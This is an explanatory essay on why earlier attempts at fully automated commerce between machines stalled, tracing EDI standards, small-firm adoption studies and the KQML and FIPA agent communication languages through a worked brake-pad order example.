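# Why earlier attempts at fully automated commerce between machines stalled

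## What a machine needs in order to buy from another machine

Automated commerce is trade in which computers do some or all of the work of finding a supplier, asking for a price, agreeing terms, ordering, invoicing and paying. In the 1960s large companies began sending each other business documents as computer data instead of paper, and much of the trade between big firms now works this way. From the 1990s computer scientists and software companies tried to create programs that could find a seller their owner had never dealt with, agree terms, place the order and pay, without anyone approving each step. This can be called open automated commerce. Several groups tried to build it, each with different technology, but for three decades it did not become an ordinary way to buy things. Since 2024 large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have prompted another round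 of attempts.

A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow when they exchange messages. The rules fix what a message may look like, what it means, which message may follow which, and what happens after an error. A standard is a document that sets out rules or formats for many people to use repeatedly. The official definition, in Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), also requires consensus and the approval of a recognised body. The computer industry uses the word more loosely, for almost any published specification that many firms might adopt, including one that a single company wrote.

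A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf with some freedom in how it does so. A program that compares suppliers and picks one has some of this freedom, unlike one that reorders from a fixed supplier whenever stock falls below 200. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal, a term taken from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of American agency law, describe a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software cannot consent, so a software agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore advise against applying the law of human agents directly to programs. They use it as a list of harms for engineers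 to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. With further training to follow instructions, it can read and write ordinary language on nearly any subject. In an LLM agent, such a model makes the decisions and can call on tools and services, for instance to search a catalogue or submit an order. Older software agents needed a full specification of their principal's preferences. *Agentic markets*, a study of the economics of LLM agents, describes them as inferring those preferences from a loosely worded goal.

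### One order for brake pads

A car-parts wholesaler wants 500 sets of brake pads at no more than 12.40 dollars a set, delivered within ten days. At the top price the order comes to 6,200 dollars. An experienced purchasing clerk could place it with a phone call, mostly because the clerk already knows whom to ring, what the trade means by a set, and what to do if the boxes arrive damaged. Two computers start with none of this. They need eight things:

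1. A connection, meaning a network over which the wholesaler's computer can reach the seller's. Without it the order never leaves the building.
2. A message format, which fixes where in the message the quantity stands and where the price. Without it the seller's program receives a row of characters and cannot tell the 500 from the 12.40.
3. Agreed meanings for the words and codes inside the format; a formal, shared definition of a field's terms and how they relate is an ontology. Without them the wholesaler expects four pads in a set, the seller counts two, and half the order is missing.
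4. An agreed order of messages, or interaction protocol: call, offer, acceptance, confirmation. Without it the seller's program may take a price enquiry for an order and ship the goods.
5. A way to find each other, such as a registry, a directory that machines can search for suppliers. Without it the wholesaler's computer can buy only from sellers whose addresses a person has typed in.
6. Proof of identity and authority, so that the seller knows who is ordering and that the wholesaler has allowed this program to spend this much. Without it the seller either refuses the order or risks shipping 500 sets to an impostor.
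7. Payment. Without it the pads sit in the seller's warehouse until a person steps in to settle the bill.
8. A remedy when something goes wrong. Without it the wholesaler has spent 6,200 dollars on pads that do not fit and has no way to return them or recover the money.

No official list of this kind exists, but this one can be checked against a document with a similar purpose. In the 1990s the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly began to define "Open-edi", a framework for electronic trade between firms that have made no prior agreement. ISO/IEC's *Open-Edi Reference Model* (2002), a draft of the second edition, gives ten functions that the supporting computer systems must perform, including communications, security, error reporting, tracking a transaction's progress and negotiating who plays which role. The ten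 functions do not include payment, and the draft leaves legal liability to local law or to a separate agreement between the firms, though the seller of the brake pads would worry about both.

The draft is much stronger on the order of messages. It assigns each side of a deal a role, such as buyer or seller, and specifies when each role may send a message. The trigger can be a message from the other side, an internal decision, an expired deadline, or an exception such as damaged goods. In the brake pad example, these rules would let the seller's computer send an invoice only after an acceptance, let the buyer's computer cancel on the eleventh day, and start a separate sequence of messages if the boxes arrive crushed. Engineers can write all these rules in advance, provided someone has anticipated the exceptions.

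Agreed meanings are harder to establish, because a machine can read a message correctly and still not know the exact terms of the deal. A price of 12.40 dollars may or may not include freight and sales tax, and ten days may run from the order or from its confirmation, with or without weekends. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well merchants' websites serve buying agents, opens with an agent instructed to book three hotel nights within a fixed budget. The hotel's page lists a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but has no information about tax, so the agent cannot tell whether the stay fits the budget. A program that reads better would not solve this, because the tax information is not on the page. In the benchmark, a task passes only if the merchant's published information settles every condition the buyer set on the full price, the cancellation or return terms,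 the date and the exact variant.

Trade required identity, authority, payment and remedy before computers existed. Desai and Riedl point out that commerce at a distance has always had to settle what makes a contract binding, what guarantees payment, and what happens after a mistaken purchase. One mistake they cite is a Washington Post journalist's ChatGPT agent spending 31 dollars on a dozen eggs. Such mistakes are easier to prevent if the principal has signed a mandate, a machine-readable record of what the agent may buy. According to *TessPay* (2026), today's commercial infrastructure cannot turn a user's intention into such defined limits, and its records give no verifiable basis for settling disputes and refunds. This assessment is not disinterested, since the paper proposes its own payment system.

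Still, its point about timing applies to the brake pads. In some new payment protocols for machines, the buyer pays before receiving the response. That works for a fraction of a cent's worth of data. But a wholesaler who pays 6,200 dollars before anyone has checked the goods carries all the risk, and if the seller ships first, the seller does. Someone both sides trust has to hold the money, vouch for one of them, or enforce the contract.

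### Trading partners and strangers

Suppose the wholesaler buys from the same manufacturer every month. Staff at the two firms can then settle most of the eight needs once, by talking to each other. They choose a format and a list of part numbers, decide which messages follow which, exchange network addresses, and agree to pay by bank transfer thirty days after the invoice. Firms that have already agreed to do business and exchange electronic documents are called trading partners. *To agree or not to agree*, an article on online contracts, explains that their contract, a trading partner agreement, can cover nearly everything that might go wrong, including how to handle disputes. It also notes that a seller on the open internet cannot expect to negotiate such a contract with each of thousands of visitors.

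Trading partners use electronic data interchange (EDI) to exchange business data automatically between their computers in a predefined structure, so a purchase order passes from one firm's system to the other's without retyping. ISO/IEC's *Open-edi reference model* (2004) attributes the high cost of an EDI link to the detailed business and technical agreement that each pair of firms must first work out. That cost is not worthwhile for a short relationship, such as a single order of 500 brake pads from a new supplier, and managing a large number of such agreements is unproductive. As a result, most EDI projects had succeeded only in long-term partnerships between a limited number of firms.

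Automated commerce has therefore had two parallel goals. One is to automate the paperwork between trading partners, while people still decide whom to trust and on what terms. The other is open automated commerce, in which machines handle trade between firms that have not traded before. Open-edi pursued the second goal. Its designers hoped that firms would publish standard scripts for common kinds of deal, after which any two firms that followed the standards could trade with no agreement beyond the decision to take part. *Distributed Electronic Trade Scenarios* (Lee, 1998) defined "open" electronic commerce as trade among parties with no earlier trading relationship, and similarly proposed a public electronic library from which they could download a script for their trade.

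Paperwork automation has largely succeeded when measured by value, though few firms use it. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 6% of EU businesses sold by EDI and 21% through websites or apps. Yet EDI-type orders brought in 11.07% of the turnover of all EU enterprises in 2024, against 8.39% for all web and app sales, according to Eurostat figures reported in Calviño's *Marketplace Usage Across the EU* (2026). Most users are large firms. Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024) reports that EDI-type sales made up 15.2% of turnover for enterprises with 250 or more people in 2022.

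American figures look higher still. Electronic orders made up 67.8% of manufacturers' shipments by value in 2019, and 81.8% in transportation equipment, which includes car makers and many of their suppliers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats 2019* (2021). But the bureau defines electronic orders broadly, including those sent by e-mail and over the web as well as by EDI, and it counts shipments between plants of the same company. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats* for 2005 put the manufacturers' share at 26.7% and found that electronic trade between wholesalers and other businesses relied overwhelmingly on proprietary EDI systems. These surveys did not cover whether a person decided on each order before the computer sent it. In many firms a person surely did, and the machines took over only the typing, posting and filing.

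### What "stalled" means

There are no comparable figures for open automated commerce because there has been so little of it to count. Not every attempt failed in the same sense. Here, an attempt counts as stalled if people built a working system or published a usable specification for trade between strangers, but firms with no earlier arrangement did not come to use it for ordinary orders. Trading partners can still use a stalled technology's message formats, and its documents can stay in force for years. ISO/IEC's *Open-edi reference model* (2010) is still a confirmed international standard, but that is not evidence that strangers trade by it.

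Under this definition, a purchase still counts as automated if a person sets limits beforehand, such as 12.40 dollars and ten days. If the person has to approve every order, the software is a shopping assistant. Online marketplaces are another borderline case. A buyer and seller on Amazon may never have heard of each other, but both have an arrangement with the operator, who supplies the search, the payment system and much of the trust. A purchase there by two machines would be automated commerce inside a closed system.

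In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, a survey of three decades of research, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026) conclude that earlier software agents stayed largely in research prototypes and closed systems, mainly because the agents lacked general reasoning and the ability to adapt. If that is right, LLM agents remove the chief obstacle. But better reasoning helps mostly with meanings and messages. It does not prove that the wholesaler authorised the order or get the money back for pads that do not fit. Petrova and colleagues expect further progress to depend less on protocol design than on the institutions that standards bodies, regulators and payment networks are now assembling.

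The history of the attempts can help separate these explanations. The main cases are EDI, the agent languages and shopping agents of the 1990s, ebXML and UDDI, the Semantic Web, and the LLM agents of 2024 to 2026. They were chosen because each left public specifications or working systems to examine, and each focused on a different part of the list of needs. Closed markets where machines already trade by themselves serve as a comparison, since there an operator supplies what strangers would otherwise lack.

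## Electronic data interchange: automation between firms that already know each other

EDI is the oldest of these attempts. People choose the supplier, and computers handle the orders, shipping papers and invoices.

### From cargo lists to X12 and EDIFACT

In the early 1960s, a few large companies had their main suppliers dial in to the companies' computers to download orders. According to *History of EDI*, an account by an EDI service firm, each company used its own format, so suppliers had to write a separate program for each customer.

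Freight companies had a similar problem with cargo documents. X12's *Awards*, a short history by the committee that maintains the main American standard, credits much of the solution to Edward Guilbert. As traffic manager of the Berlin Airlift in 1948, Guilbert concluded that cargo lists had to reach the airfield before the plane, in a layout that everyone knew. In the 1960s, at the chemical company DuPont, he designed standard electronic messages for cargo that one trucking firm carried.

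In 1968 railways, airlines, truckers and shipping lines formed the Transportation Data Coordinating Committee to write common standards. Its members first assumed that a shared list of codes would be enough, but a program cannot use a code for "ton" without instructions for finding it in the message. Earl Bass, an engineering administrator, then wrote a manual that set out a fixed structure for messages, which the committee published in July 1975. It defined 189 data elements (single values such as a date or a quantity, each with a type and a permitted length), 68 segments (lines that group related elements) and 45 transaction sets (complete documents built from segments).

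The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) later gave this structure national status under a committee called X12. The committee's history dates this to 1977, while the U.S. Department of Defense dates it to 1979. In the 1980s the United Nations developed an international counterpart, EDIFACT (Electronic Data Interchange for Administration, Commerce and Transport). Both are document standards, or published formats for business documents, but they represent the same information differently. A quantity of 500 sets is `500*ST` within an X12 order line and `QTY+21:500:SET'` in EDIFACT, so a program written for one cannot read the other without a translator.

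### The brake-pad order as a message

In X12 a purchase order is transaction set 850. The car-parts wholesaler's order for 500 sets at 12.40 dollars, due within ten days, could look like this, inside outer envelopes that carry the two firms' electronic addresses:

```
ST*850*0001~
BEG*00*SA*PO10482**20261201~
ITD*01*3*****30~
DTM*063*20261211~
N1*ST*EXAMPLE PARTS WAREHOUSE 4*92*0004~
PO1*1*500*ST*12.40**BP*WH-2207*VP*BPX-118~
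CTT*1~
SE*8*0001~
```

An asterisk separates elements and a tilde ends a segment. Where asterisks stand side by side, the sender has left out an optional element.

| Segment | Content |
|---|---|
| ST | Start of a document of type 850, with control number 0001 |
| BEG | An original (00), stand-alone (SA) order, number PO10482, dated 1 December 2026 |
| ITD | Basic payment terms (01): payment due 30 days after the invoice date (3) |
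| DTM | Do not deliver after (063) 11 December 2026 |
| N1 | Ship to (ST) warehouse 4, under the buyer's own code (92) 0004 |
| PO1 | Line 1: 500 sets (ST) at 12.40 dollars; buyer's part number (BP) WH-2207; seller's part number (VP) BPX-118 |
| CTT | The order has one line |
| SE | End of the document, which has eight segments; the control number again, as a check |

ST has three meanings here: start of a document, ship to, and set. A program can tell them apart only by position. The message also leaves out how many pads make a set and whether the price includes freight. An optional segment can specify whether freight is included, but somebody at the wholesaler must have looked up part BPX-118 in the seller's catalogue beforehand to find the number of pads.

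The seller's computer first returns a functional acknowledgement (997), which confirms only that the message arrived and that its syntax was correct. The seller accepts the order in a separate message, the purchase order acknowledgement (855), which it can also use to refuse the order or propose a different price, quantity or date. When the truck leaves, the seller sends an advance ship notice (856), which can list each carton's contents with the barcode on its label.

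The invoice (810) follows. It lists the total of 6,200 dollars as 620000, because X12 omits the decimal point and assumes two decimal places in that element. A program without this rule would read a bill for 620,000 dollars. The wholesaler's computer compares the order, the record of goods received and the invoice, and releases the payment if they agree. According to figures reproduced in Schwandt's *Electronic Data Interchange* (1997), purchase orders made up 44% of EDI documents in 1995, invoices 24% and shipping notices 14%.

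### What surrounds the message

Firms could connect their computers directly by telephone line, but most used a private network called a value-added network (VAN). The sender uploaded a document in an electronic envelope, and the VAN forwarded it or left it in the receiver's mailbox. VANs also kept logs and backups. They charged by the thousand characters, according to TechTarget's *Why do EDI standards dominate for electronic transactions?*, so a firm's bill rose as it exchanged more documents.

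The hub, the large buyer that sets the format and terms for its smaller partners, publishes an implementation guide. X12 has far more options than any single firm uses, and the guide lists the optional segments that suppliers must handle and the codes that the hub allows. Two hubs can both follow X12 and still order the same brake pads differently. If one sends the order above, another might count single pads, four to a set, under a part number of its own:

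```
PO1*1*2000*EA*3.10**BP*77-4410~
```

Both lines are valid X12, and both total 6,200 dollars. A program set up for the first hub would not recognise part 77-4410, and if it ignored the unit code EA ("each"), it would ship 2,000 sets. The supplier therefore keeps a translation map for each hub. The map links every element of that hub's message to a field in the supplier's system, and converts pads to sets and the hub's warehouse code to a street address.

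Before the first live order, the two firms usually sign a trading partner agreement. In the United States, one reason was the Uniform Commercial Code, under which a court will generally not enforce a sale of goods for 500 dollars or more without a signed writing. Around 1990, it was unclear whether an electronic message met this test. The American Bar Association published a model agreement that year. In it, the partners adopt electronic codes as signatures, agree not to contest an order merely because it was electronic, and set when a message counts as received. Identity, authority and remedy, three of the eight needs on the brake-pad list, therefore rest largely on a paper contract between firms that can find and sue each other.

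### Why a common standard did not remove the cost of each link

A group of *n* firms that all trade with one another contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 firms and 499,500 for 1,000. If each pair invents its own format, each pair needs its own programs. A common standard was meant to replace these with one translator per firm, so 1,000 firms would need only 1,000 translators. VANs achieved something similar for connections, because one mailbox could serve many partners. But each pair still needed its own guide, map, testing and agreement.

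In practice, each firm trades with only some of the others, and suppliers do most of the mapping. If 500 suppliers each sell to five of 20 hubs, there are 2,500 links. With four types of document on each link, each supplier needs 20 maps, or 10,000 across all suppliers. Each hub needs only four, or 80 across all hubs, because it can require all its suppliers to follow its guide. Whenever a hub changes its guide, all its suppliers have to change their maps for that hub.

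Khazanchi (1999), in *The Nature and Structure of Impediments to EDI Adoption and Integration*, mailed a questionnaire to 353 small and medium-sized firms in Kentucky that already used EDI and received 86 usable replies. Of those 86 firms, 87% used a value-added network (VAN) or similar network, and nearly three quarters used the X12 standard. However, 13 worked with more than one standard and 18 with more than one kind of connection.

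Respondents rated 31 possible obstacles, and 70% called high start-up costs a somewhat or extremely serious challenge. Fifty-one percent said the same of customers' ever-changing requirements, and 49% of the lack of uniform standards, more than twenty years after the 1975 manual. Only 26% said so of legal issues, perhaps because the signed agreements had already dealt with them. The survey probably understates the obstacles because it did not include firms that had considered EDI and declined.

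### Rip and read

Khazanchi cites a *Computerworld* estimate that about 80,000 American companies used EDI in 1995, or 1.3 to 1.6% of the 5 to 6 million with revenue above one million dollars. Estimates from the time do not agree well (Schwandt gives just over 40,000 organisations worldwide for 1994), but in all of them EDI users are a small minority.

In *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations*, Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter (1995) investigated why small firms adopted EDI. In the summer of 1993 they interviewed managers at seven suppliers to the government of British Columbia, which was planning to move its purchasing to EDI. All seven suppliers had fewer than 200 employees. The researchers had looked for small firms that already used EDI but found only two.

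Among the other five, the firms willing to adopt EDI were the ones that depended more on the government. A food wholesaler that made 20% of its sales to the government was willing, although its manager saw little advantage in EDI beyond speed and less paper. A one-person engineering firm with two computers and no fax machine was also willing. A video and print company and a commercial printer, both well equipped with computers but less dependent on the government, were unwilling. The video company's manager called EDI "a pain in the neck to implement".

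Five of the seven firms studied in one programme planned to receive orders on a separate personal computer, print them and process them by hand. A bare EDI connection could cost a few hundred dollars, whereas linking it to the firm's other software could cost more than $10,000. Seven cases from one programme, five of them based only on what firms intended to do, cannot establish how common this was, but the practice was familiar enough in the trade to have a name. Propson (2000), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About EDI, But Were Afraid to Ask*, calls it "rip-and-read": the supplier accepts the transmission, prints it and types the order into its own system. Propson explains that car makers would not deal with suppliers who lacked EDI, so the technique kept small firms in business without giving them the savings.

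It was probably the sensible choice for many of them. About two thirds of Khazanchi's firms exchanged fewer than ten EDI documents a day, and 21% fewer than one. If we assume for illustration that each document saved five dollars of clerical work, a firm with one document per working day would need about eight years to recover 10,000 dollars. Chau and Hui (2001), in *Determinants of Small Business EDI Adoption*, found a similar attitude in a survey of 627 small businesses in Hong Kong, 38% of which had adopted EDI. Perceived cost was a major obstacle, and the owners gave weight to immediate savings but little to long-term strategic benefits. The EDI service they were asked about was for filing trade documents with the government, so the result may not fully apply to dealings between firms.

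EDI did not bring small firms new customers either. One owner wrote to Khazanchi in 1997 that two years of quoting to the American federal government by EDI had taken hundreds of hours and produced no orders, although the quotes covered more than two million dollars' worth of products.

### Who gained from EDI

Large buyers could save a great deal. Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995), in *Business Value of Information Technology*, analysed a decade of data from Chrysler's assembly plants. After controlling for production volume, model mix, parts complexity and engineering changes, they estimated that better information exchange with suppliers saved about 60 dollars per vehicle. Savings from preparing and sending documents electronically brought the total to more than 100 dollars per vehicle, or 220 million dollars a year. These estimates do not include what Chrysler's suppliers spent.

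Wang and Seidmann's *Electronic Data Interchange* (1995), an article in *Management Science*, uses a theoretical model to explain how suppliers can end up worse off even if each one adopts EDI by choice. The model has one buyer and several competing suppliers, whose cost of making one more unit rises as they make more. When one supplier adopts EDI, dealing with it becomes cheaper for the buyer, who pays it a premium and orders more from it, and the other suppliers lose sales.

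In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppliers A and B each make their first set of brake pads for 10 dollars, and each further set costs one cent more than the one before. For every set it buys, the wholesaler pays the supplier what that supplier's last set cost to make. Paper documents cost the wholesaler another 60 cents a set to handle, and EDI documents cost it nothing. The wholesaler would buy 400 sets if each cost 12 dollars in total, including handling, and one set fewer for every cent above that.

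| | Neither uses EDI | Only A uses EDI | Both use EDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid to A / B (dollars) | 11.80 / 11.80 | 12.20 / 11.60 | 12.00 / 12.00 |
| Sets sold by A / B | 180 / 180 | 220 / 160 | 200 / 200 |
| Profit of A / B before the cost of EDI (dollars) | 162 / 162 | 242 / 128 | 200 / 200 |
| Wholesaler's gain from the trade (dollars) | 648 | 722 | 800 |

Suppose EDI costs each supplier 60 dollars over the same period. A adopts it because doing so raises its profit by 80 dollars before that cost. This lowers B's profit by 34 dollars, and B can then gain 72 dollars before the cost of EDI by adopting, so it does too. Each supplier ends up with a profit of 140 dollars after paying for EDI, down from 162, while the wholesaler is 152 dollars better off. If EDI cost 100 dollars instead, A would refuse, but the wholesaler could pay A 30 dollars to adopt and still come out ahead.

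In the published model too, the buyer and the final consumers may be the only ones who gain, whether the buyer orders its suppliers to adopt EDI or subsidises them. Subsidy can be the better policy where the buyer's benefits are large and the suppliers' costs are high. If those costs are high enough, the buyer may do best with only some suppliers on EDI. The office furniture retailer among Iacovou's seven firms had been subsidised by a supplier rather than a buyer. That supplier, which provided 60% of the retailer's purchases, had paid for its system and trained its staff.

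### Cheaper messages and fewer suppliers

Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1987), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, had predicted that computer networks would favour open markets. A firm that buys a part on a market spends more on searching, comparing and negotiating than one that makes the part itself or buys it from a fixed supplier, but suppliers who compete and produce at scale can make the part more cheaply. If computers lower the cost of coordination, the market loses its main disadvantage and should gain a larger share of trade. They expected this most for products that are easy to describe and not made for one particular buyer, a description that fits brake pads well.

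Clemons, Reddi and Row (1993) agreed that firms would buy more from outside, but expected them to buy from fewer suppliers and for longer, a shift they called the "move to the middle". A supplier will invest in the systems, training and quality that a relationship requires only if it expects enough business in return. Each link also has a fixed cost for the buyer.

Suppose a paper order costs the buyer 20 dollars to process, an EDI order costs 2 dollars, and setting up each supplier for EDI has a fixed cost of 2,000 dollars. A firm that places 1,000 orders a year would pay 20,000 dollars on paper. In its first year of EDI, it would pay 42,000 dollars with 20 suppliers but only 10,000 with four.

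For EDI, the evidence favours Clemons and colleagues. Wang and Seidmann offer their model partly to explain why many companies cut the number of their suppliers after introducing EDI, even though each transaction had become cheaper. But EDI is not a clean test of the 1987 prediction, because it lowered the cost of sending messages to existing partners without lowering the cost of adding new ones. Lowering that second cost was a main aim of ebXML, EDI's would-be successor, and some people hope language models can do it by translating between formats.

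### EDI today

EDI is still in use but has not spread much further. In the European Union, its share of enterprises' turnover was 11.2% in 2022, according to Eurostat, and hardly changed over the next two years. The share of web and app sales grew by about a quarter in that time, based on figures that Calviño reports. The gap between large and small firms also persists. Among enterprises that sold electronically in 2022, 39% of medium-sized ones received EDI-type orders, compared with 19.6% of small ones. These figures are an upper limit for X12 and EDIFACT, because Eurostat counts any structured message that a computer can process automatically, including newer formats.

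American statistics do not isolate EDI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing* data for 2022 use the bureau's broad definition of electronic orders, and the survey question is broader still. The bureau's *E-Commerce Questions for Legacy Annual Surveys and the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) shows that it also covers goods whose movement firms merely coordinated over electronic networks. The bureau's high share for manufacturers is therefore a poor measure of how many orders travel as X12 messages.

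EDI remains in use partly because the law requires it in some fields and the largest retailers demand it from their suppliers. HIPAA, the American health insurance law of 1996, requires X12 messages for administrative transactions in health care, according to the reference page *ANSI ASC X12*. Walmart told its suppliers in 2002 that it would send orders only by EDI, and suppliers who had paid for the software then used it with other customers too. TechTarget reports that more than 100,000 American companies use EDI. It says few leave because switching would save them very little, now that converting between EDI and newer formats is routine and internet connections have removed most of the VAN charges.

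Another reason a large retailer insists on its own format is that its warehouses can check in thousands of cartons by scanner only if every supplier sends a ship notice in the layout its systems expect. If it makes an exception for one small supplier, it needs an extra translation map or a clerk to type in the data. A brake pad maker that wants to sell to the retailer still has to persuade someone in the purchasing department before it receives the implementation guide.

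## KQML and FIPA: a common language for software agents

With EDI, people at two firms agree on what each message will mean before their computers exchange any. In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to avoid most of that preparation by designing general languages in which a software agent could ask, offer, accept or refuse, regardless of what the goods were or who had written the other agent.

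The idea came from speech-act theory, a part of the philosophy of language. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) trace the theory to J. L. Austin's book *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin pointed out that people use sentences to do things as well as to describe them. For example, a buyer who says "I accept your offer" accepts it by saying so. John Searle later separated the kind of act from its content. The content "500 sets at 12.40 dollars" can belong to a question, an offer or an acceptance. The theory also separates an act from its effect on the listener, so an offer that nobody accepts is still an offer. In an agent language, the performative is the part of a message that gives the kind of act.

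### From KQML to FIPA

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) was the first language for software agents that many research groups shared. It came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme begun around 1990 with modest funding from American government agencies, mainly the defence research agency DARPA. According to Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, the programme aimed to let expert systems and databases built by different groups use each other's knowledge. Its researchers wanted one notation for statements, an ontology to define the words in them, and KQML to show what the sender was doing with a statement, such as asking about it or asserting it.

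*The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) gives the example of an agent called joe that asks an agent called stock-server for the price of IBM shares. Joe's message has the performative `ask-one` and the content `(PRICE IBM ?price)`, in which the question mark shows the blank to fill. The reply has the performative `tell` and the content `(PRICE IBM 14)`. Software that handles KQML messages does not interpret the content, except to find where it ends, so the same message format can carry a share price or an order for brake pads. KQML also provided for facilitators, agents that keep a registry of services and match agents that need a service with those that can supply it.

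No official body controlled KQML, and a group could add its own performatives or support only one or two of the existing ones. Labrou and colleagues reported that after eight years of use, different KQML implementations generally could not work together. Agent names also caused trouble, because a name like "joe" contains no network address and doesn't show which list of names it belongs to.

In 1996 companies and universities founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association registered in Geneva, to write standards for software agents. Many early members were telecommunications and electronics firms, including British Telecom, France Télécom, Siemens and NEC. FIPA's language looks almost the same as KQML, but it has a controlled list of performatives and a formal definition of each. The definitions drew heavily on Arcol, a language France Télécom had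 developed for computers that converse with people. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 performatives. Several suit a purchase directly, including `cfp` (call for proposals), `propose`, `accept-proposal` and `refuse`.

### The brake-pad order as a call for proposals

FIPA's own example of a call for proposals asks a seller for an offer on 50 boxes of plums. On the same pattern, the car-parts wholesaler's agent could ask a manufacturer for 500 sets of brake pads at no more than 12.40 dollars:

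```
(cfp
  :sender (agent-identifier :name buyer@wholesaler)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name sales@padmaker))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name sales@padmaker)
        (sell brake-pad-set 500 (deliver-by 20261211)))
      (any ?x (and (= (price brake-pad-set) ?x)
                   (<= ?x 12.40))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology car-parts
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id pads-118
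  :reply-with call-1
  :reply-by 20261202T170000000Z)
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cfp` | The performative: this message is a call for proposals |
| `:sender`, `:receiver` | The names of the two agents |
| `:content` | The sale that the buyer wants, and the unknown price `?x` with its upper limit |
| `:language` | The notation of the content, here FIPA's own logical language, SL |
| `:ontology` | The vocabulary that defines words such as `sell` and `brake-pad-set` |
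| `:protocol` | The interaction protocol that the two agents will follow |
| `:conversation-id` | A label that every message in this negotiation repeats |
| `:reply-with` | A label for the answer to quote, so that the buyer can match it to this call |
| `:reply-by` | The deadline for proposals, 17:00 on 2 December 2026 |

This is easier to read than an X12 order, and a program can tell from the message which vocabulary it needs. But that vocabulary has to exist, and both programs need to have it. The message does not specify dollars or the number of pads in a set. If the `car-parts` ontology (invented for this example) does not define these, the two agents are no better off than two firms with different EDI guides.

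The formal definition of `cfp` also allows only one unknown per call. The price is the unknown here, so the delivery date has to be a fixed requirement. In FIPA's example, an offer of a flight is an incompatible answer to a call for train journeys from Frankfurt to Munich. A manufacturer's offer to supply the pads for 11.50 dollars in twelve days would also be incompatible, even though the wholesaler might have been interested in it.

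The value `fipa-contract-net` refers to an interaction protocol that Reid Smith and Randall Davis devised for distributing tasks among computers. FIPA's *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification* (2002) added messages for rejection and confirmation. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends the call to five manufacturers. One refuses, three propose prices of 12.30, 12.10 and 11.90 dollars, and the fifth does not answer. At the 17:00 deadline the agent stops waiting, and under the protocol it automatically rejects any later proposal. Without the deadline, one manufacturer that never replied could hold up the purchase indefinitely.

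The agent then sends `accept-proposal` to the cheapest bidder, for a total of 5,950 dollars, and `reject-proposal` to the other two. Proposals are binding, so the winner is now committed to delivering. It sends `inform-done` once it has delivered, or `failure` if it could not. The whole purchase takes thirteen messages, and no person has to read any of them.

The protocol gives much less detail on what happens when a deal goes wrong. Either agent can reply at any point that it has not understood, which may end the exchange and void the commitments already made. The buyer can also cancel at any point, and the two agents should then end the exchange in a way acceptable to both. FIPA explicitly leaves the effects of cancelling out of the standard, so the protocol does not settle who pays if the truck is already on the road. It also does not cover payment, or boxes that arrive crushed after the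 manufacturer has sent `inform-done`.

### Platforms, directories and JADE

FIPA also specified the environment in which agents run, called a platform. Each platform has an agent management system, which keeps the name and address of every agent there, like the white pages of a telephone book, and controls which agents may run. The directory facilitator works like the yellow pages. A pad manufacturer's agent registers with it as a seller of car parts, and the wholesaler's agent searches it for sellers. A message transport service carries messages between platforms over HTTP, the web's protocol, or other network protocols.

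The best-known implementation was JADE, a Java framework that Telecom Italia released as open source in 2000. It gave programmers much of the code ready-made. Its *ContractNetInitiator* component, for example, covers the buyer's side of the contract net. Programmers extend it by writing the methods that handle replies, such as the one that compares bids, and can start another round of bidding with a single command.

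For the brake-pad order, FIPA supplied a message format, a sequence for messages, a way to find sellers and a field for pointing to agreed meanings. It did much less to help the wholesaler decide which sellers to trust. A directory facilitator does not guarantee that an agent's registration is accurate, so an impostor could list itself as a pad manufacturer. The wholesaler also has to know which platform's directory to search.

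### The formal meaning of "inform"

FIPA hoped that exact definitions would prevent the drift into dialects that had spoiled KQML. It defined each performative by what the sender must believe or intend before sending the message, and by the effect that the sender wants. For `inform`, where agent *i* tells agent *j* that a statement φ is true, the definition is:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
    FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
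    RE:  B_j φ
```

FP stands for feasibility preconditions, the conditions that must hold for the sender. `B_i φ` means that *i* believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that *j* definitely believes φ to be either true or false. `Uif_j φ` means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". So *i* may inform *j* of φ only if *i* believes φ and does not believe that *j* already has a view on it. RE stands for the rational effect, here that *j* comes to believe φ. The sender aims at this effect but must not assume it, since *j* might not trust the sender.

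Suppose the manufacturer's agent believes that the 500 sets left the factory on 8 December. It may `inform` the wholesaler's agent of this if it has no reason to think that the other agent has a view. If it believes that the wholesaler's agent is inclined to think so but is unsure, the right performative is `confirm`. To correct a mistaken belief, it must use `disconfirm`. In Labrou's formal definition of KQML, by contrast, an agent could `tell` another something only if it knew that the other wanted to know. A manufacturer's agent therefore could not volunteer the news that a shipment was late, though Labrou and colleagues noted that an extra performative would easily fix this.

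FIPA built its other performatives mostly out of `inform` and a few similar basic acts. If the wholesaler's agent *i* accepts a proposal from the manufacturer's agent *j*, the definition reduces to this:

```
<i, accept-proposal(j, <j, act>, φ)>  ≡  <i, inform(j, I_i Done(<j, act>, φ))>
```

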